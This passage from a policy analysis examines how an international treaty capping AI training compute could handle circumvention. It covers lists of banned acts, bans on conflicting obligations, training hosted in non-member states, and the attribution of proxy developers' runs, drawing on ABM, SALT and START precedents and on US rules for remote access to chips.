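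The main objection to lists is that they become outdated, and a lawyer can then treat whatever is missing as permitted. This happened to the ABM Treaty. Article V, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, bans developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air or in space, or on mobile launchers on land. But the treaty listed the components of 1972, and by 1985 the Reagan administration was interested in lasers.

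The negotiators foresaw new technology and agreed in a separate statement that if ABM systems "based on other physical principles" were created, specific limits would be "subject to discussion" and agreement. In October 1985 the administration used this statement to argue that it could develop and test lasers in space. It reasoned that the parties would not have needed the statement if Article V already covered lasers. Opponents replied that the treaty described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" missiles, launchers and radars, so the list was only illustrative. The administration said it would keep to the stricter reading in practice, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid a similar dispute by stating that an update procedure does not imply that anything is lawful in the meantime.

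Updating by negotiation was also slow. The ABM Treaty did not precisely define the boundary between the strategic defences it limited and the defences against shorter-range missiles it allowed. The United States and Russia began negotiating that boundary in 1993 and signed agreements in 1997. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) reported that some members of Congress still feared the United States would hold back its own systems to avoid disputes with Russia. The agreements had not entered into force when the United States left the treaty in 2002.

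The MIRI draft avoids part of the problem by limiting training runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list kept by the technical body. If the list goes out of date, the treaty becomes stricter, because new techniques are forbidden until the body approves them. Such a list works in a monitored data centre, where inspectors can read the code before training starts. It would be impractical for the many ways A might help H, since A would need permission for every kind of foreign trade not yet on the list.

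### What thirty-day changes cost

The Director-General's thirty-day emergency power covers the FLOP thresholds, the size of a covered chip cluster and the boundaries of restricted research. It applies only where waiting would pose a security risk, and a change lasts beyond thirty days only if the Executive Council approves it. The Director-General could therefore add a new training method to the restricted research within hours, but extending the ban on assistance to cover training as well as research would require an amendment.

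A second route, for ordinary changes, shows how easily drafters leave gaps. Article III lets the technical body propose changes needed to implement six named articles, but not Article VIII. Yet Article VIII directs the body to use the Article III process to modify the research categories. A government that disliked such a change could argue that the body had the power to make it only in an emergency.

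Rules that can change quickly are less predictable. Suppose inspectors approve a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP in A, which would take 2,000 H100s a little over nine days. After a week, when the run has used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the Director-General lowers the ceiling to 5 × 10^23. Articles III and IV make no exception for runs already under way, so A would have to halt the run, and the company could resume only with the technical body's approval.

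The boundary for researchers is less precise than a numerical threshold, and it has already changed between drafts. Article VIII in *If Anyone Builds It* restricted any improvement to frontier methods that made models more capable or AI more efficient. The later text restricts only methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation required. A scientist might reasonably think an experiment falls outside those words and later learn that it does not.

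It would be hard to keep national law up to date with the list. Mark and Scher warn that American rulemaking may be too slow for AI, so an emergency change could lapse before an agency had written the matching regulation. Congress could try to save time by making it a crime to violate whatever version of the international list is in force, but American courts might refuse to enforce additions that Congress had not approved. In 2006, a federal appeals court declined to enforce as law later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals.

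States that join later would give up the most control. The United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, and together they can amend the treaty for everyone. Other parties can recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them. A party that objects to a new restriction can leave only after sending its covered chip clusters to a place the council approves or having them disabled. Joining would in effect mean consenting in advance to whatever the two founders later put on the list. Removing restrictions could also be difficult. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that researchers have given little attention to how parties would weaken or end such an agreement.

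Drafters could reduce these drawbacks by limiting what an emergency change does. For thirty days, it could require companies to stop the newly restricted work, without making anyone liable for what they did before receiving notice. Criminal penalties would wait until the council had approved the change and each party had put it into national law. Other parties could also have the right to reject a permanent addition within a fixed period, as members of some environmental treaties do. That would restore their consent, but a state that rejected the addition could become the next H.

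## The case for a ban on conflicting obligations

A ban on conflicting obligations constrains governments less than a general clause or a list of named acts, because it limits only the other international commitments they may make.

### The wording from 1972 to 2010

The ABM Treaty contains the simplest version of this ban. In Article X, as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, the two governments promise not to take on international obligations that "would conflict with this Treaty". SALT II repeats the sentence word for word in Article XIII, immediately after its general anti-circumvention clause.

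Three later treaties kept the ban on conflicting obligations but changed the wording around it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. START I, signed in 1991, reduced the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia agreed on lower limits in New START in 2010, which expired in February 2026. New START's text is in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

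| Treaty | What a party may not assume | What else the article contains |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, Article X (1972) | "Obligations" that conflict with "this Treaty" | Nothing |
| SALT II, Article XIII (1979) | The same | Nothing |
| INF Treaty, Article XIV (1987) | "Obligations or undertakings" that conflict with "its provisions" | A promise to comply with the treaty |
| START I, Article XVI (1991) | The same as INF | Talks on ambiguities; an exemption for existing cooperation |
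| New START, Article XIII (2010) | The same as INF | Both START I additions; a ban on transferring the limited weapons |

The added word "undertakings" matters for AI because governments often make technology deals through memoranda that are not legally binding. According to the official American analysis of New START, available from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, "obligations or undertakings" covers informal arrangements between governments as well as formal written agreements. Under the ABM wording, A could argue that a memorandum with H creates no obligation and so cannot conflict with the treaty.

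The change from "this Treaty" to "its provisions" probably narrowed the promise. Under the older wording, B could at least argue that a pact conflicts with the treaty because it defeats the treaty's purpose, but the newer wording requires B to name the provision that the pact conflicts with.

Neither START treaty has a general clause against circumvention like the one in SALT II. START I instead used that clause's opening words, about "viability and effectiveness", to introduce its ban on conflicting obligations. Officials still called the subject non-circumvention, and the White House fact sheet on START I summarized the transfer ban under the heading "Noncircumvention and Third Countries".

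### Why both sides accepted it

The SALT draft of November 1975, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, has consecutive articles on circumvention in general, transfers and conflicting obligations. The first two are in brackets, as Soviet proposals that American officials wanted to delete and postpone. The third has no brackets and repeats Article X of the ABM Treaty, with "Agreement" in place of "Treaty".

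The two delegations were still arguing over what counted as a heavy bomber, so an article without brackets is good evidence that they found the promise easy to accept, but weaker evidence that either side valued it. Both had agreed to the same sentence three years earlier, and it restricted them little unless they planned to sign something it would forbid. The bracketed articles, by contrast, would have restricted what the United States was already doing with its allies.

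A promise not to take on conflicting obligations can be useful even if it is easy to make. If A breaks it, the main evidence is the document A signed, and B does not have to prove why A signed it. B can also complain on the day A signs, before anyone has delivered a chip or started a training run. A's ministers may welcome the promise when an ally asks for help with a forbidden run, because they can say they have already agreed not to give it.

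B does have to find out about the document. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires members to register their treaties, but not their non-binding memoranda. Since 2023, American law has also required the State Department to report significant non-binding arrangements to Congress and to publish most of them. B would need a similar promise from every party, or it might never learn of a memorandum between A and H.

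### What counts as a conflict

The treaty between A and B forbids each party from conducting a training run above 10^24 FLOP or permitting one on its territory. An agreement to host H's run in A would conflict with the treaty, since A could not keep both promises. An agreement for A's government laboratory to train the model in H would also conflict, at least if "conduct" covers what A does abroad.

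It is less clear whether the ban would cover an agreement to supply H with chips. A could deliver 4,000 H100s to H and still have no forbidden run at home, so strictly speaking, there is no conflict. The agreement would conflict with the MIRI draft, which would deny non-parties unsupervised access to such chips. What the ban covers depends heavily on the rest of the treaty. Drafters who want it to cover supply must either restrict supply elsewhere in the treaty or define a conflicting commitment as one that would help anybody exceed the ceiling.

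Even a broad definition would leave out private contracts, such as a company's rental of a data centre in H. It would also leave out help that A gives without promising it. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two Gulf companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. At half speed, 35,000 of these chips could perform 10^24 operations in well under a day. But an export licence is a permission under American law, and the government can grant one without taking on any obligation to the other state. If A approved every shipment to H this way and signed nothing, B could not invoke the ban.

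Nor does the ban affect a company that splits a run at home, because no other government is involved.

### When two treaties clash

Suppose A ignores its promise and signs a binding pact to host H's training run. Article 30 of the Vienna Convention covers conflicts between treaties on the same subject. If all the parties to the earlier treaty also join the later one, the later one prevails where the two are incompatible. B has not joined the pact with H, so the AI treaty still governs between A and B, while the pact governs between A and H because it is the only treaty they share.

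A is then obliged to B to refuse the data centre and to H to provide it. Article 30 does not settle which promise A must keep, and it preserves the claims of whichever state A fails. A's earlier promise to B not to sign the pact does not by itself make the pact void. H keeps its rights under the pact because it never agreed to the AI treaty.

The Central American Court of Justice ruled on a conflict of this kind in 1916. Nicaragua had granted the United States the right to build a canal across its territory, although an 1858 treaty required it to consult Costa Rica first. The court found that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's rights, but declined to declare the canal agreement void because the United States was not subject to its jurisdiction. It ruled similarly the next year in El Salvador's case over an American naval base. Nicaragua rejected both judgments, and the agreement with the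 United States remained in force for decades.

A ban on conflicting obligations gives B a claim against A, but it does not cancel A's promise to H. Drafters could reduce the problem by requiring A to state in every future AI agreement with a non-party that the agreement is subject to the AI treaty. Under Article 30, the AI treaty would then prevail. H would have consented to that, so it could not complain when A refused to host the run.

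A non-binding memorandum is easier to abandon. A state can withdraw from a political undertaking "without legal penalty", as American officials explained in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, a commentary on START I's political declarations. A could therefore drop such a memorandum with H and risk only angering its ally.

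### The exemption for British missiles

The United States has supplied Britain with submarine-launched missiles since the 1960s, first Polaris and then Trident. START I could have put that relationship in doubt. Its First Agreed Statement, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements*, bars the parties from transferring the weapons the treaty limits, and Article XVI forbids conflicting obligations. But both rules exempt "any patterns of cooperation, including obligations", that existed between a party and a third state at signature.

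The word "patterns" extended the exemption beyond existing agreements to the relationship as a whole. The ban on conflicting obligations wouldn't have affected existing sales agreements anyway, because a party can't "assume" an obligation it already has. But Britain would need spare parts, support and eventually new missiles, which might require new agreements.

Soviet negotiators tried to limit the exempt cooperation to the Trident II missile and, when that failed, to submarine-launched missiles. The United States refused both. The two governments then described the cooperation differently in the statements they exchanged on 29 July 1991, printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statements* (1991). The United States described a long-standing effort to maintain and modernise Britain's nuclear deterrent, and said this pattern of cooperation "currently includes" the sale of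 Trident II. The Soviet Union took note of a pattern that "currently consists of" supplying that missile. It added that it might withdraw if changes to the pattern circumvented the treaty and altered the strategic balance.

The negotiators did settle some practical questions. American officials said that any long-range missile launched from American soil would count as American, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*. Launches from British submarines were a matter for Britain. The United States also had to notify the Soviet Union of transfers under the exemption, which let Moscow see whether the cooperation was growing.

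Only the United States benefited, because the Soviet Union declared that it had no patterns of cooperation involving the transfer of such weapons and, according to the American commentary, was therefore barred from starting any. New START kept the arrangement, and Russia again acknowledged the American cooperation with Britain. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' copy of the American analysis, "pattern of cooperation" was still undefined, but it was broader than any particular sales agreement.

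The exemption worked, in that British Trident submarines entered service and Moscow never carried out its threat to withdraw over them. But it covered only one ally, and both governments expected that ally's force to stay small.

Other treaties show what can happen without an exemption. In 1987, the INF negotiations stalled over West Germany's 72 Pershing 1A missiles, for which the United States held the nuclear warheads. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute by promising to dismantle the missiles once the superpowers had eliminated theirs. The ABM Treaty had no exemption either. When the United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001, it complained that the treaty prevented it from developing defences against long-range missiles with its allies (statement reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2016).

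### Two existing AI agreements

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on an AI partnership and announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Under the terms the White House published, the Emirates promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. They also promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones, to keep American technology from reaching unauthorised users.

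Neither promise conflicts with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because neither requires a training run of any size. The campus could spend all its time running finished models for customers. It could also exceed the ceiling quickly. If each H100 and its share of the cooling needs about 1.4 kilowatts, 5 gigawatts would power roughly 3.5 million H100s, enough to perform 10^24 operations in about ten minutes at half speed. Under the MIRI draft, an American commitment to keep supplying the campus would conflict with the treaty unless the Emirates joined or accepted supervision of the chips.

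In September 2025, the United States and Britain signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum stating their intention to cooperate on AI infrastructure, researchers' access to computing power and the use of AI in science. Washington suspended work under it that December during a trade dispute. The ABM Treaty's wording wouldn't cover the memorandum, which states that it creates no legally binding obligations. New START's wording would cover it, but the memorandum wouldn't conflict with a training ceiling because it doesn't commit either government to a run above one. A joint project to develop much more efficient training methods would conflict with the MIRI draft, which forbids parties to assist such research.

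Both agreements could therefore remain in force under a treaty that only set a ceiling. Under a fuller treaty, the parties would have to decide what to do about the chips and the research.

### A general exemption or a dated schedule

The simplest solution would be to copy START I and exempt all patterns of AI cooperation that exist at signature. This would reassure allies, and the parties would not have to reveal confidential agreements or negotiate over each one.

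A general exemption for existing patterns of cooperation would be a poor choice for AI. The United States had one exempt partner under START I, whereas it has chip and data-centre arrangements with many countries. The exemption could also allow transfers to grow without limit. If A had been supplying H with 20,000 H100s a year, it could call a shipment of 200,000 newer chips the modernisation of an existing pattern, much as Britain moved from Polaris to Trident. By agreeing to the exemption, B would have accepted the kind of transfer that the ban was meant to prevent.

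A dated schedule would list each exempt agreement in an annex. The entry for A and H could name the data centre, the total computing capacity that A may supply and the date the exemption ends. Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents would stop A from replacing old chips with the same number of much faster ones. The entry should exempt only the supply of chips, so A still could not help H with a training run above the ceiling. A would notify B of deliveries, as the United States had to do under START I.

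The schedule would be harder to negotiate. Soviet negotiators failed to confine the British exemption to a single missile, and an American government might be just as unwilling to cap its AI cooperation with a close ally. The parties could keep sensitive entries confidential between themselves, but H would have to trust B with the details. Any agreement that A forgot to list would lose its protection, so the parties would need a short period after signature to make corrections.

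They would also need to choose the cut-off date. If every agreement signed before the treaty were eligible, A and H could spend the last months of negotiations signing as many as possible. An earlier date, such as the day the governments announced the talks, would remove most of that incentive.

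## Hosting by allies and other states outside the treaty

With a dated schedule, B would know how many chips A may supply to H. The schedule would not settle whose training run it is when a company in A rents a data centre in H and directs the work from home. A can say the run belongs to H, which has promised nothing, but B will say it belongs to A.

### Four tests for whose run it is

Drafters could make responsibility depend on where the chips are, who owns them, who controls the run or who receives the model. The tests disagree about the rented data centre, and each gives some wrong answers:

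| Test | Whose run is it in the rented data centre? | Wrongly caught | Wrongly missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial: where are the chips? | H's | H trains a model on a military base it operates in A, which A's inspectors may not enter | A's company trains in H and copies the weights home |
| Ownership: who owns the chips? | H's, because a firm in H owns them | A bank in A holds title to chips in H because it financed them | A's company sells its data centre in H and rents it back |
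| Control: who directs the run? | A's | A support engineer in A restarts failed jobs for a developer in H | A's company orders a model from a firm in H, which designs and runs the training alone |
| Benefit: who receives the model? | A's | A researcher in A downloads weights that a developer in H has published | A's company tries out a method in H, keeps the lessons and deletes the weights |

The territorial test is the easiest to apply. A large data centre is hard to hide because of the electricity it uses, and each government already has authority over its own land. But A passes this test in the case that worries B, so the treaty can't rely on it alone.

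Ownership is also fairly easy to establish, unless shell companies conceal it, but a rule based on ownership does little to prevent evasion through renting. If a company sells its data centre and rents it back, the run is then attributed to H instead of A, even though nothing in the building has changed.

Control suits a ceiling better, because whoever designs a run decides how large it will be. Drafters could define control as the power to choose the size and design of the run, which would exclude the support engineer. The evidence would be contracts, login records and training code. The cloud provider in H would hold some of it, but A's company should have copies, which A can order it to produce.

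The benefit test needs a similar limit. If it covers only those who arranged to receive the model before training began, it excludes the researcher who downloads published weights but still covers the company that ordered its model from a firm in H, which the control test would have missed. The control test covers the experiment whose weights the company deleted.

A treaty could therefore hold state A responsible for runs on its own territory. For runs abroad, it could hold A responsible if people or companies under A's jurisdiction controlled the run or arranged in advance to receive the result. Ownership would then mainly help inspectors decide where to look.

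### How much training already happens abroad

The best-documented cases of training abroad involve Chinese companies. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, Blackwell chips that are a little over twice as fast as the H100.

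American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the whole Southeast Asian data-centre market is forecast to grow to more than $30 billion by 2030. According to Tan, much of this computing power will go to Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. Many of those contracts could still be running when a treaty took effect, so its drafters would have to decide what happens to them.

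Tan also reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. That figure shows demand, but not how many entities succeeded or how much computing power they used.

Most of this activity seems to have been lawful. In May 2026, when Tan wrote, American law let Chinese companies rent such chips even in data centres inside the United States. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. In a separate matter of suspected smuggling, American authorities are investigating whether the company diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report.

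A rental the size of INF Tech's, 2,300 chips, would matter a great deal under the treaty between A and B, because the treaty's ceiling is well below today's frontier. At half their peak speed, 2,300 B200s could perform 4 × 10^24 operations in under three weeks. Some analysts doubt that individual rentals are large enough to matter, and Tan notes that INF Tech's chips could adapt a frontier model but were far too few to train a new one.

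In a treaty between the United States and China, State A could just as well be China, and H could be an American ally such as Japan.

### The American rule on rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, advised in 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that was not allowed to buy a chip could therefore still rent access to one.

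BIS narrowed that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was meant to prevent circumvention through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to or for certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later, and that linked data centres count as one. Operators that were already serving such customers have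 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable.

This rule combines several of the four tests. It applies in any foreign country, whoever owns the data centre. The words "to or for" cover both the company that uses the chips and the company that benefits. Whether such a company is restricted depends on its headquarters and ownership.

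The BIS threshold would be too high for the treaty between A and B. BIS defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, an American measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 H100s. At half speed, 750 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month without triggering the rule. BIS counts the capacity available at one time, whereas the treaty counts all the computation that goes into a model.

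The rule also appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, since selling chips to an American company at home is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by redefining exports to include remote access. An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The revised bill had passed the House but had not become law when ABC News covered the new rule in mid-November 2026. A milder bill, introduced in June, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) by the news agency IANS.

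Cloud providers would do much of the checking under any such law, and customers can mislead them. Tan mentions hiding a user's location and spreading a training run over several data centres. BIS already struggles to enforce its controls on physical chips, but it has some practice in making companies screen remote users. Conditions for certain chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, require the buyer to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

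Ownership tests have caused diplomatic trouble. In September 2025, the United States extended its restrictions on companies on an export blacklist to any firm in which they held at least half the shares. China retaliated against both this rule and tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The United States then suspended the rule for a year under a trade deal, as International Trade Insights (2025) reported. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that a narrower rule, its licensing requirement for advanced chips, applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

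A treaty could avoid some of this friction, because each party would police its own companies. If China had agreed to the ceiling, Chinese officials would tell Tencent not to exceed it in Japan. Host states might still object. Tan expects Southeast Asian governments to resist American rules for data centres on their soil, as the rules would cost them customers and revenue.

A and B could also attach conditions to chip exports, as the United States does. A's export licence could require the operator in H to identify its customers and refuse any run above the ceiling. The operator would accept this as a condition of supply, so the treaty would not need to impose a duty on H.

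### Renting to outsiders in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, parties would supply AI chips only to other parties, but customers from non-parties could still rent monitored chips inside a party's territory. The proposal leaves tighter bans as an option.

Under this arrangement, a hospital or software company in H could use chips in A, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used. Any training there would be subject to the ceiling because it would take place on A's territory. H would also have less reason to build data centres of its own. A similar argument supports letting Chinese companies keep renting from American clouds. Tan notes that this may give American intelligence agencies a view of Chinese AI development, although cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' work.

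The drawback is that H would get some of the benefits of membership without accepting any limits at home. Scher and colleagues would offer access to AI infrastructure as one inducement to join, but that inducement is weaker if outsiders can rent the same chips. Parties could preserve some of it by serving members first or charging outsiders more.

A complete ban on rentals would make membership more attractive, but it would also give non-members a stronger reason to find chips elsewhere. Monitored rental is probably the better default, because it keeps more of the world's computing where inspectors can see it. The parties could reserve a ban for states that host forbidden runs.

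### A host with chips of its own

H may have bought its chips years before the treaty. The 15,000 B200s in Tencent's deal could complete the company's run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP in under three days. Scher and colleagues would look for existing chips through supply records, intelligence, electricity use, whistleblowers, compulsory reporting and short-notice inspections. H has not agreed to the last two, so B would have to rely on the others. The draft also envisages tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms to show what chips are doing, but H's older chips would not have them.

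If A's company directs a run on those chips, the control test still makes A responsible, because A could order the company to end the run and punish it for refusing. A has no such power over H's own developers if they train a model on H's chips for H's use. The four tests rightly do not attribute that run to A.

Few countries could make advanced AI chips without help from the parties or their close partners. A new manufacturer would need ASML's machines and large amounts of advanced memory, most of which comes from South Korea. Critics of American cloud controls fear that the controls would push third countries towards Chinese chips, though Tan adds that Chinese suppliers currently have very few to export. Under a treaty between the United States and China, both countries would have agreed to restrict the supply of chips.

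### The Soviet claim about allied submarines

B may not accept that no party to the treaty is responsible for H's own runs, especially if H is a close ally of A. The Soviet Union had a similar complaint in 1972, because the first SALT agreements limited American and Soviet missile submarines but not British and French ones. On 17 May, nine days before the signing, Semenov stated that the Soviet Union would accept up to 50 modern missile submarines for the United States and its NATO allies together, of which 41 were American. If the allies went beyond the submarines they already had or were building, he said, the Soviet Union would have the right to "a corresponding increase" in its own.

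Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, replied a week later that the United States "does not accept the validity of the considerations in that statement." Semenov repeated the statement on the day of the signing, and Smith gave the same answer. The Soviet claim therefore had no agreed legal force, but Washington could tell from it how Moscow might react if the allies built more. Moscow raised British and French weapons again in the missile talks of the early 1980s and in 2023, when President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START.

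An AI treaty could include such a right in its text. If an ally of A trained a model above the ceiling, B could train one too. A would then have a reason to restrain its allies, and B would not need to prove that A was involved.

The comparison with submarines is weak, however. An extra Soviet submarine might have restored a balance between two forces, but if an AI treaty's ceiling exists to stop anyone from building a dangerous system, a second forbidden training run adds to the danger. A right to match the other side's allies makes more sense in a treaty meant only to stop one side from getting ahead.

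Drafters would also have to define "ally". The United States has mutual defence treaties with dozens of countries, while China has one with North Korea, so a test based on formal alliances would mainly affect the United States. Allies do not always do as they are told. France, for example, built its nuclear force partly to be independent of Washington. A safer version would let B demand talks, or suspend some of its own less important duties, if a named ally exceeded the ceiling.

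### Bringing the host in

Getting H's consent would usually be better. H could sign a side agreement to accept the ceiling for data centres on its territory, report large runs and admit inspectors, without taking on the rest of the treaty.

Scher and colleagues propose a side agreement for Taiwan. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but neither the United States nor China recognises it as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of Taiwan's nuclear facilities are a precedent. They take place under arrangements that include a 1971 agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

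The INF Treaty also depended on host states. The United States had missiles covered by the treaty in Belgium, Britain, Italy and West Germany, and was preparing a base for more in the Netherlands. Soviet inspectors needed access to all these bases. Three days after the superpowers signed the treaty in December 1987, the five host governments signed an agreement with Washington that allowed the inspections, and they also exchanged notes with Moscow. B should likewise ask H for a direct promise. If H has promised only A, B has no claim against H when a guard turns B's inspectors away.

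The five governments had agreed to host American missiles and wanted the treaty to succeed. H might want more in return, such as chips or guaranteed access to computing power. And once H had signed, A's company could move its next training run to another country. A could address both problems by promising that its companies would carry out large training runs abroad only in states that had signed a side agreement. H would then have a commercial reason to sign, and B would not have to pursue each new host.

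A side agreement is therefore more useful to B than a right to match H's runs, because it can prevent the forbidden run. But it is slower and depends on H's willingness to sign.

### Evidence for choosing a test

The best test depends partly on how companies organise their training abroad, and there is no good public count of the different arrangements. The examples Tan names are all rentals, which favours a control test over an ownership test. But they became known because Chinese companies were using restricted American chips, so they may not be typical. If most large runs abroad used chips that the developer owned through a subsidiary, an ownership test would catch nearly as much as a control test and would be easier to prove. If companies mostly ordered models from foreign firms, a benefit test would matter more. Licence applications under the new American rule could partly show how common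 each arrangement is during 2027, if BIS published totals by type of customer and arrangement.

It is also uncertain whether inspectors could reliably tell who controls a run. A and B could test this before signing by having cloud companies in several countries set up twenty small training runs, some directed from abroad, some directed by local developers and some carried out under contract for a foreign customer. Inspectors from A and B would separately examine the records a host could realistically provide and decide who controlled each run. If they often disagreed, or if local staff following instructions from abroad could fool them, the drafters should rely less on who controls a run and more on side agreements that put the data centres under inspection.

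## Developers acting for a state or company bound by the treaty

Inspectors might conclude that a firm in H designed and directed a forbidden run on its own. B may still suspect that the firm is a proxy developer, meaning a company or institute that does restricted work for a state or company bound by the treaty. B can then try to hold A responsible by arguing that the firm's conduct legally counts as A's own, which lawyers call attribution. It can also argue that A had a duty to stop its nationals and companies from taking part, whether or not any official was behind the run.

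### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

The International Law Commission's (2001) articles on state responsibility set out general rules for when conduct is attributed to a state. Under Article 4, the conduct of any government body, including a province or city, counts as the state's own. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their powers or disobey orders while acting in an official role. So if a province in A quietly helped a local developer rent chips in H, A would be responsible for that help even if the national government had forbidden it. Local officials sometimes protect valuable companies. In the mid-2010s, for example, some local governments in northern China under-reported air pollution until Beijing sent its own inspectors.

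Under Article 8, a private company's conduct counts as the state's only if the state instructed the company to do it, or directed or controlled the company while it did so. International courts have disagreed about how much control this takes.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice to treat everything the contras did as American conduct. The United States had financed, trained and equipped these rebels, but the court refused. It held that the United States would be responsible for the contras' alleged abuses only if it had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place.

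The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb convicted of war crimes. Its appeals chamber held that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough, without proof that the state directed each operation. The state still had to do more than finance and equip the group. According to the International Law Commission, it also had to take part in planning and supervising military operations.

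In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that overall control was not the test of state responsibility. The Bosnian Serb army had depended on Belgrade for money and supplies, but the court did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia.

Funding alone therefore fails both tests. If A's science ministry pays half the budget of a laboratory in H, the laboratory's training run is not attributable to A. If the ministry also approves the research programme and sends officials to supervise it, B might succeed under the overall control test, although nobody knows whether a court would apply a test for armed groups to a laboratory. Under the effective control test, B would have to prove that the ministry ordered or directed the specific run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the best evidence of that would probably be in A's files.

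Paying for the run can still be a breach in itself. In *Nicaragua*, the court held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, and found that even giving them money was unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's affairs. If the AI treaty prohibited funding, B could complain about the ministry's payment without proving whose run it was. Without such a rule, B has little to rely on. Article 16 of the commission's articles makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state commit a wrongful act, but H never accepted the ceiling, so it has done nothing wrongful.

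State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct the state's either. The commission's commentary treats a state-owned company as separate from the state, unless the company exercises public powers or the state uses its ownership to achieve the particular result. If a state-owned telecoms company from A built a cluster in H and exceeded the ceiling with a training run there, B would still have to show that A's government wanted the run.

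### What a duty to prevent adds

Serbia lost part of the 2007 case even though the massacre was not legally its own act, because the Genocide Convention requires its parties to prevent genocide as well as not to commit it. The court found that Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, knew there was a serious risk of genocide, and did nothing to prevent it. A state under this kind of duty does not have to succeed, but it must use all the means reasonably available to it, and the more influence it has, the more it must do.

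The same reasoning would fit A's company. B would have to show that the company was within A's jurisdiction, that A knew or should have known what the company was planning, and that A could reasonably have done more, but B would not have to show that A's government ordered the run.

The MIRI draft words this duty in two ways. Each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence, but only promises not to permit training runs above the limits. A government can hardly "permit" a run it has no reason to suspect, whereas "prevents" could put A in breach whenever a run takes place, however hard A tried to stop it.

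The stricter reading has a precedent in Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. Governments can accept this because few companies launch rockets and a launch is hard to hide. Few companies can train a model with 10^24 FLOP quickly, so similar responsibility would be reasonable for runs at home. It would be harsher for runs abroad, where A has no inspectors and may not see the electricity bills.

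Another problem with a duty to prevent is that, under Article 14(3) of the International Law Commission's articles, a state breaches it only when the event occurs. B could watch A ignore its companies' plans for months and have no complaint under this duty until a run passed 10^24 FLOP. A run would reach that threshold in about six days on 4,000 H100s at half speed.

The reporting duty in the draft by Scher and colleagues partly solves this, since A would breach it as soon as a company within its jurisdiction began an unreported run above 10^22 FLOP. A party that discovers a run above the permitted size must also report and halt it. Drafters could also require each party to license large training runs by its companies, at home and abroad, from the day the treaty takes effect. If A failed to pass a licensing law, B could then complain before any company had rented chips.

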